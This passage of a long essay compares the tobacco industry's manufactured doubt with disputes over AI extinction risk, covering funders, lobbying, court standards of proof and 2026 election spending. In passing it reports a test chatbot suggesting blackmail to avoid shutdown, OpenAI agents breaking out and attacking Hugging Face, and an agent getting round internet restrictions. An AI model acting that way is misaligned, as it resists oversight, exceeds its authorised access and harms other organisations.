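But Baum didn't find a campaign in 2018. Sceptics were not buying advertisements, and they were mostly not attacking the scholars they disagreed with. One had published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, and then apologised for it. Baum saw only hints of politics, such as Mark Zuckerberg's scepticism when Facebook was under pressure over fake news, and he accepted that suspicions about Zuckerberg's motives might be only conjecture. That part of the paper is now out of date, because Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme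 Sockpuppets*, have since linked fake accounts that mock "doomers" to a political fund with ties to OpenAI.

Baum declined to say who was right about the risk. He noted that superintelligence might never arrive, or might be harmless, and that even if it were dangerous, regulation might make matters worse, in which case politicised scepticism could do some good. His restraint is useful because comparing people to tobacco companies tends to make them look wrong before anyone has examined their arguments, since everyone now knows that cigarettes cause cancer.

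He also saw that companies might do the reverse and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so escape regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. Kayser-Bril accused them of something close to this eight years later. But if a company's wish to avoid regulation can explain both reassurance and alarm, neither is much evidence of that motive.

### Tegmark reverses the charge

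Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, was less cautious. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, he told the *Guardian* that the big technology companies had distracted the world from the risk of extinction, and according to Times News (2024) he blamed corporate pressure for the shift. He compared the companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's, which had delayed regulation of smoking for decades. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* lists the same parallel among the topics of an earlier podcast interview.

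Tegmark makes the same distraction charge as Timnit Gebru, but with extinction and present harms swapped. Gebru had called extinction talk a diversion by people with money in AI, whereas Tegmark said the companies would rather discuss almost anything other than extinction. Both think a powerful industry is keeping attention on a lesser problem to delay rules about a greater one, but they disagree about which problem is greater.

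To establish his version, Tegmark would have to show that attention had moved away from extinction and that the companies had caused the shift. The second claim is doubtful, because Meredith Whittaker, the editors of *Nature* and many others had spent the previous year asking governments to talk less about extinction and more about present harms. If governments did so, they may have been listening to the industry's critics.

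Gebru and Tegmark could also both be right, about different companies. Nick Clegg of Meta dismissed fears about AI, while the heads of three rival companies signed the 2023 statement. After the cigarette makers agreed on a common position at the Plaza Hotel, it made sense to speak of what "the industry" wanted, but it makes less sense for AI companies that contradict one another in public.

Tegmark's version is a better parallel with tobacco than Kayser-Bril's in one respect, because a company that steers discussion from extinction to bias makes its product look safer, as the cigarette makers wanted to do. But the cigarette makers disputed existing evidence, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will kill everyone. Some of the doubt about extinction is therefore Proctor's native ignorance, which no company had to manufacture.

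### A study of corporate money changes sides

After interviewing Tegmark in 2023, the journalist David Sirota wrote *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, a version of which ran in Jacobin as *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*. The original opens with the possibility that AI could end all human life, then says that technology companies are copying the cigarette makers to protect their profits from that fear. Sirota's evidence is a study Tegmark had sent him, which found that 58% of academics working on AI ethics were looking to big technology companies for money. He argues that lobbyists could use such academics to keep legislators from learning how dangerous AI might be.

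Sirota's main example of this lobbying was companies' effort to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Kayser-Bril's account centres on the same law in the same months, but he says the companies talked about extinction because they feared the Act. Sirota says they fought the Act partly to prevent any legislation about extinction. The lobbying is compatible with either account, since a company that dislikes a law will lobby against it whatever it believes about extinction.

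*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the study Sirota used, has a different subject. It examines whether technology companies influence academic research on the ethics and fairness of AI, which is largely research on present harms. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist in Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, of Harvard Medical School, named the study after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists who would speak against limits on second-hand smoke.

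They looked in the technology industry for four purposes that tobacco money had served in universities: improving the tobacco industry's image, giving it a say in what universities did, steering researchers towards some questions and away from others, and helping it find academics who were already sympathetic. They found something similar for each. According to leaked documents, for example, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to a big technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

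The 58% comes from a count of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, and could tell from public information how 33 of them were funded. Of those, 19 had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted money for graduate study and past jobs, including internships, the number rose to 32 of the 33.

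Those figures show that company money is common. But the phrase Sirota quotes, "looking to Big Tech for money", suggests a present dependence, while the count includes even a single award from years ago. The ethics specialists were also not unusual, since 48 of the 83 professors working on AI whose funding was known, again 58%, had received direct company funding. Abdalla and Abdalla say that the industry's general interest in AI may be a large confounding factor. The numbers therefore don't show that companies singled out their critics for funding, though companies could still influence critics without singling them out.

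Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend to distort research, which they say they can't prove without internal documents like those historians have for the tobacco industry. They argue that funding distorts research even if nobody intends it to, because academics who need grants will drift towards questions the funder likes. They are sometimes less careful, writing that companies "attempt" to influence scientists, but they state the disclaimer plainly. Sirota does attribute intent to the companies when he calls the funding a trick that has become Big Tech's strategy.

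Abdalla and Abdalla were open about why they chose the comparison with tobacco. In early discussions, well-meaning colleagues had insisted that peer review would protect them from a funder's influence. The pair found that the comparison provoked a "negative gut reaction", which made people examine the funding more critically. They accept that the analogy is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy.

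They worried that company money would make research on present harms less critical. Researchers might treat fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical fix, and stop asking the broader questions that people outside the industry raise. This worry does not concern extinction, and Sirota's inference that corporate money explains why academics give little attention to catastrophe goes beyond what the study measured. The study is also awkward for Kayser-Bril's side. If companies can soften criticism of discrimination by funding the critics, they have less need to distract from it with talk of extinction.

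### Oreskes on uncertainty

Naomi Oreskes, who wrote *Merchants of Doubt* with Erik Conway, discussed AI in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. The episode notes list techniques that industries have used since tobacco: exploiting uncertainty, funding fake experts and shifting blame to individuals. According to the notes, the interview covers what these techniques mean for AI, but they don't specify a harm, so they don't support either Tegmark's position or Gebru's. An AI company could use any of these techniques against a complaint about a biased hiring program or against a warning of extinction.

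People also need to learn to tell genuine scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt, according to the notes. This is much harder for extinction than for present harms. A company that disputed the *Gender Shades* results on face analysis could repeat the test. No such test exists for whether AI will kill everyone, so a company that doubts it may be manufacturing doubt or pointing out that nobody knows.

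### The claim that donors manufactured the alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, offered a different account in November 2025. He wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors has paid to frighten them, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks cited poll results in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

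In Sacks's account, the people who warn of extinction take the role of the tobacco companies. He accuses a wealthy group of paying for research and publicity to change what the public believes, as those companies did, but to alarm people rather than reassure them.

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture, who has mapped hundreds of organisations working on existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud. She says the largest source by far was Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

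Her total is more than a billion dollars, and she explains how she reached it in a post on X preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*. Two summaries of public data had come to $500 million and $883 million, but neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raises them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for roughly half of the total, depending on which summary is used.

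The total also covers more than publicity. Roytburg describes it as money for efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, and some of Open Philanthropy's share paid for technical research on controlling AI, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic. A grant for a mathematician isn't propaganda in any ordinary sense, though a sceptic could reply that the tobacco committee also paid for honest science. AlgorithmWatch cited Open Philanthropy's grants as a sign that extinction was crowding out present harms, and Sacks cites them to explain why Americans dislike AI at all.

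Some of the money does pay for persuasion. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the Tarbell Center, which runs a fellowship for journalists, had received between $100,000 and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a drive to recruit people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel since the start of 2025, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

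The methods were not always scrupulous. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about one that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The timing is a problem for Sacks's explanation, however, because the public distrust appeared before the donors' effort to reach mass audiences had got very far. For about a decade the donors had aimed mostly at elite institutions such as universities, think tanks and government, and the Inquirer describes the turn to mass audiences as a recent change of strategy. The poll gap also gives his explanation little support, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic history as well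 as in their exposure to effective altruists.

### The replies

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and saw enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a better answer. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaires talk about. If the donors had manufactured public distrust, people would probably distrust AI for the donors' reasons. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found in its own research that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI.

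That reply has weakened somewhat. In a poll from the autumn of 2026, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though 80% expected widespread job losses. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these figures and attributes the surge in attention to events that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

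The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the same events as part of a premeditated effort. The Review, a conservative student newspaper, says that effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI laboratories. Its evidence is largely a chain of past jobs, donations and shared funders. One leader of a group that helped with the letter had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Such links make it likely that many of these people knew each other, and someone plainly organised the letter, but the donors didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

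Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, answered that no fake grassroots campaign could get over 100 million views on X in a day, as Coxon's message had. If money could buy that, it added, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a fair point about reach, but it doesn't rule out earlier paid campaigning that prepared people to listen. Mowshowitz argues that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing such fears, which they would hardly do if the fears were marketing. This counts against the idea that the companies are behind the alarm, but not against Sacks's claim that donors are.

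Some of Sacks's allies do accuse the donors of having a financial motive. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and others say that "doomers" are promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI laboratories, but he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies. TNW points out that philanthropic money for AI safety, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets, depends on the same handful of companies. Regulation that favoured Anthropic might make such donors richer, but some of the groups they fund are asking for a halt to AI development, which would presumably cost the donors a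 great deal.

Sacks had financial interests too. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that his investments had benefited from policies he helped write, according to SFist's *Trump’s Silicon Valley ‘AI and Crypto Czar’ David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025). He called the report a "nothing burger".

Weiss-Blatt has also borrowed from the climate dispute more directly. In an article of April 2026, collected in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she accuses a documentary about AI of "false balance", which means presenting two sides as equal when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. Critics of climate coverage used the phrase about reporters who gave deniers equal time. Weiss-Blatt puts the people who warn of extinction in the deniers' place, and objects to placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry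 Potter fan fiction. The comparison works only if AI experts agree with each other roughly as much as climate scientists do. Many AI experts reject the forecasts of doom, but hundreds of researchers signed the statement of 2023, so a film that shows both sides is showing a real division.

By the autumn of 2026 the accusation had become close to government policy. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in the same week of September, and Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* how officials cast its followers as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Trump called the risk from AI a hoax and said a conspiracy against data centres was helping China. A White House memo accused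 the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely. Others in the movement said it has no leader or spokesman, which would make a coordinated plot harder to run, though a few large donors can influence a field without giving anyone orders.

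Critics of the administration then said that its campaign, too, was a distraction, drawing attention away from growing public concern about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money going into both camps had polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

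### The three stories compared

All three accounts are still in use. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an October 2026 ITWeb column, draws on tobacco and climate history to warn against an agenda centred on hypothetical superintelligence, much as Kayser-Bril did in April. The table states each accusation as its proponents would.

| Who tells it | Who deceives | What is hidden | Who gains | What is delayed |
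|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser-Bril | Executives of AI companies, by warning of extinction | The harms AI causes now | AI companies, which avoid rules on the products they already sell | Regulation of discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms |
| Tegmark and Sirota | Technology companies and their lobbyists, with help from academics they fund | The risk that AI kills everyone | AI companies, which can go on building more powerful systems | Safety rules for the most powerful systems |
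| Sacks and Weiss-Blatt | Rich donors and the organisations they pay for | That the alarm comes from a few donors and not from the public | The donors' organisations and, in the pro-industry funds' version, Anthropic | American AI development, to China's advantage |

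## How was manufactured doubt proved, and does the record of the AI companies meet that standard?

In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the big American cigarette makers had run a racketeering enterprise to defraud smokers. Her ruling is the firmest finding of intent in the history of manufactured doubt. The government's proof is a useful standard for judging the AI companies' record, whether executives are accused of talking up extinction to divert attention or of playing it down to protect their business.

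### The racketeering case

The government sued nine manufacturers and two trade bodies in 1999 under RICO, a law best known for its use against organised crime. The trial lasted nine months. Eighty-four witnesses testified in person and 162 in writing, and the evidence included almost 14,000 exhibits, according to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeal ruling that upheld most of Kessler's judgment.

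Fraud requires intent, so the government had to show that particular people meant to deceive. Direct evidence of intent is rare, and courts may infer it from the circumstances. The appeal judges described a sequence that justifies the inference. The company's own research supports a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive, and its internal memos accept that conclusion. Then a chief executive or another senior official tells the public the opposite. A court may infer that the official meant to deceive, even if nobody can prove that he received a particular memo. Reckless disregard for the truth also satisfies the intent requirement.

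The files contained many such sequences. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute warned his boss that someone might one day find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". William Farone, who spent eighteen years at Philip Morris, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said smoking doesn't cause disease.

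The appeal judges doubted that a court can infer a company's intent by combining what many employees knew, so they looked for the individuals who had made, ordered or approved a statement. Kessler also treated companies separately where the facts differed, and found that Liggett had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking causes cancer and cooperating with the government. The government did not have to prove that anyone bought a cigarette because of the lies, only that a reasonable buyer would have cared about the subject, so the case established what executives intended but not how many smokers they fooled.

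The case was also mainly about false denials. A company can fund honest research to distract people without anyone saying anything false, so historians rely on planning documents, such as Addison Yeaman's note, to show that distraction was the purpose. The same difficulty would arise with an AI executive who sincerely fears extinction and also finds the subject convenient, because his private beliefs would match his public words.

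Kessler also ordered the tobacco companies to keep publishing their internal litigation documents for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006). No court has ordered AI companies to do anything comparable.

### Comparing funders

Some methods of proving manufactured doubt don't need secret files. In a 1998 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, San Francisco, examined why review articles on passive smoking disagreed. They collected 106 reviews and had assessors rate each one's quality without knowing who had written it. They then checked whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

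Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also tested whether a review's quality, topic, year or peer-review status could explain its conclusion. None did, but industry ties multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" verdict by about 88. This tendency of funded research to reach conclusions that suit the funder is called the sponsor effect.

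A sponsor effect can arise because the industry sought out scientists who already agreed with it, because its money changed their minds, or both. The numbers don't show which of these happened, or whether anyone at a tobacco company intended the result. They don't even show which group was wrong, since the authors without industry money might have been the biased ones. Barnes and Bero's result looks damning because other evidence had shown that passive smoking is harmful.

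The Grey Hoodie study of technology companies' funding of universities doesn't meet this test, because it didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded academics. A researcher could do for AI what Barnes and Bero did for smoking by collecting reviews of extinction risk, hiding the authors' names, and comparing the conclusions by funder. She would have to treat donors who worry about extinction as an interested party alongside the companies, because those donors pay for much of the research.

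### Comparing private and public texts

Supran and Oreskes found a way to compare what a company says to different audiences. In their 2017 study of ExxonMobil, they sorted 187 documents into 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 paid advertisements in the *New York Times*. One of them coded each document's position on whether people are warming the planet as acceptance, doubt, both or no position. Both then separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

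Among the documents that took a position on human-caused warming, about 80% of both the peer-reviewed publications and the internal papers accepted it, compared with 12% of the advertisements.

To get these figures, Supran and Oreskes had to separate reasonable doubt from unreasonable doubt. They counted doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about whether humans were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion. This choice matters a lot for the internal papers, nearly all of which date from before the panel's first report. Without it, 61% of the internal papers that took a position were mixed, and only 17% simply accepted human-caused warming. The contrast with the advertisements does not depend on this choice, because the companies were still paying to promote doubt in the late 1990s,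 after the panel had reported.

If a company's advertisements contradict what its scientists write, that might only mean that the scientists and the advertising staff never spoke to each other. Supran and Oreskes could go further because they also had evidence that, by 1988 or 1989, Exxon's communications strategy included an aim to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. They judged that the company had misled the public. They also found that it had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it, and they took no view on whether it had broken any law.

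This method suits the AI dispute because the two accusations imply opposite results. If executives promote a fear they don't share, their public statements about extinction should be graver than their internal papers. If they suppress a fear they do share, the internal papers should be graver. Nobody can yet make this comparison properly, because most of the internal papers are secret. No scientific panel has reached an agreed finding on extinction either, so there is no fixed date after which doubt became unreasonable.

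### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The best private record so far comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later left, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Both sides published emails to support their case, and more came out at trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists exhibits that go back to before the laboratory had a name.

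On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message, in which he answered "almost definitely not" and suggested that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Musk replied about two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* records that a month later Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than seven years after these emails.

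Altman had said similar things in public that February, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk's private messages also matched his public warnings. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

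So the founders voiced fear of AI before they had a product to protect or a European law to weaken. This adds to the evidence that companies did not invent the fear in spring 2023. Tobacco executives, by contrast, told the public the opposite of what their own staff had told them.

The emails are weaker evidence of sincerity than they first appear. Altman was writing to Musk, who was very rich and already known for warning about AI, so anyone hoping for his support had a reason to sound worried. Philip Morris's scientists had no such reason when they told their bosses that smoking caused disease. Much of the correspondence is also about who would control AI, which is a different fear from extinction. Musk worried that DeepMind's founder would create a dictatorship. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes how, by 2017, two of Musk's co-founders worried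 that he would have too much power if OpenAI succeeded.

The clearest gap between private plans and public image concerns secrecy. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that as the laboratory got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk had agreed that it need not always share its science. The exchange would have surprised people who took the company's name literally, but it doesn't show that anyone was insincere about the danger.

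Lawyers also chose these documents to win an argument about OpenAI's structure. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI complains that Musk cherry-picked from the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. Neither side had any reason to search for a memo about distracting legislators from discrimination, so the lack of one in the published exhibits is very weak evidence that none exists.

### What executives say in public

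Most leaders of the richest technology companies play down the risk of extinction, though they would presumably join in the talk about it if that talk served the industry as a whole. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

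There are exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that humanity might one day lose control of AI. But at the end of 2024 Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had said plainly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The public warnings came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three companies whose chief executives signed the statement.

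These remarks come from interviews, which nobody has sampled systematically. They also don't show that the industry is innocent of hype. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so all three could have profited from alarm while leaving others to spread it. Still, the remarks make it hard to argue that "Big Tech" as a whole is promoting the fear of extinction.

Even the executives who gave the warnings became more cheerful as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". He didn't mention extinction in his September 2024 essay about the coming "Intelligence Age". A month later Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published a long essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer".

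The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), a commentary published on a marketing firm's website, describes this as a change of sales pitch. It argues that frightening talk about AI signalled to investors that the product was powerful, but scares the cautious corporate buyers whom companies need before they go public. In June 2026 it predicted that companies would quietly stop talking about extinction.

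The timing fits that account, but it fits equally well if Altman and Amodei had always been afraid and toned down what they said under pressure from investors and lawyers, or if they had become less afraid. The prediction also did badly when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September and Altman publicly agreed with it, as ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported.

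The AI industry also has a rough equivalent of Farone in Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about extinction. He added that "This is not a marketing stunt", Obsolete reported. Farone's testimony was damaging because it contradicted what his company had been telling the public. Coxon's warning largely agrees with what Anthropic's leaders have said, so it supports their sincerity. A similar warning would be more awkward for a company whose chief executive dismissed the subject while its engineers were just as frightened. But Coxon wasn't under oath, and he had worked at only some of the companies.

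### Lobbying in Brussels and California

Executives can make statements with little consequence, so what companies ask of legislators may be better evidence. Kayser-Bril thinks companies talked about extinction to protect themselves from the EU's AI Act. If so, their lobbying papers should make some use of extinction risk.

The best-known document from the AI companies doesn't appear to meet that standard. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI wrote to European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself "a high-risk system". *Time* magazine reported this in June 2023. "High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's AI Act that covers uses such as hiring and has nothing to do with extinction. OpenAI was making the usual company argument that a rule should apply to particular uses of a product, not to the product itself. Officials could weigh that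 argument without any mention of extinction. This is only one document, and lobbyists also talk to officials in person, but it shows that companies had a direct way to resist rules on present harms.

California's SB 1047 is a better test because it dealt with catastrophic risk. A company that wanted legislators to worry about future disasters instead of present harms had good reason to welcome it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the bill's sponsor made many of them, told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

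OpenAI and Google both fought a law against the kind of danger that Altman and the head of Google's own laboratory had warned about in a signed statement. The companies may have wanted to talk about the danger without being regulated, as Ryan Calo suspected. But their opposition doesn't establish that they disbelieved the warnings. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and someone can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is bad.

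### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies' disagreement became much more expensive in the midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future was on one side. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, and it wants a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

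Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter oversight, was on the other side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. The table shows the results reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled.

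| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Tie to an AI company | OpenAI's president, as a private donor | Anthropic, as a corporate donor |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is inflated because it backed many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. The two networks fought mainly over the primaries. An analysis by *The Intercept*, summarised in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election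 races.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores in a New York primary, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores was the architect of a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to guard against disasters, so he was an odd person to oppose if Leading the Future's donors wanted politicians to concentrate on catastrophe.

Public First, meanwhile, helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to Congress. That law mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. People who worry about extinction thus paid to help elect one of the country's best-known legislators on present harms. They may have backed him because he was willing to regulate AI in general, but a fund trying to suppress discussion of discrimination would not have done so.

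### Whose money is it?

The best evidence of deliberate diversion by people close to the AI companies comes from the work of Build American AI, the non-profit sister group of Leading the Future. It doesn't have to disclose its donors. In the spring of 2026 a marketing agency working for it offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz and other people with large online followings deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. An agency staff member said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans.

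This resembles the tobacco companies' talk of viruses and air pollution quite closely. It directs people's fear at something other than the sponsors' products and suggests that rules on those products would help a rival.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors the industry, also linked Build American AI to an account called "John Doomer". Whoever ran the account posed as someone terrified of AI and replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If the link is right, people on the industry's side were spreading alarm about extinction to discredit those who feel it.

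An OpenAI spokesperson told *Wired* that the company had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". In June the company wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. *Obsolete* doubts that the separation means much. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and told *Wired* that his donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped set up the network, though he says he has no part in its daily operations or decisions. The director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and the company again denied providing funding.

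The tobacco judges would have asked what Brockman and Lehane knew and approved, and whether they were acting for their employer. Public reports don't answer either question. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. It would be useful to know why, given what had happened at OpenAI that summer.

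### What the pauses show

Critics had argued since 2023 that executives who believed their own warnings would stop building, and in 2026 some of them briefly did. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more work in September, when another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

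Several AI companies had also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter about the speed of AI development, but endorsing a letter commits a company to very little. Their decisions to delay products are better evidence, because delays cost money.

The pauses suggest that the companies treat danger as more than a talking point, but a company could have paused without believing that AI might cause extinction. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, which is a present harm and a legal liability, and any firm would want to prevent a repeat. Obsolete adds that AI researchers are scarce and have leverage over their employers, so OpenAI may have been fairly open about the attack because hiding it would have turned its own staff against it.

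Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That could mean it takes the danger less seriously than it claims, or that it thinks pausing alone would only let a more careless developer take the lead. Altman used much the same reasoning in his first email to Musk, and it is convenient for anyone who wants to continue developing AI.

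### The companies one by one

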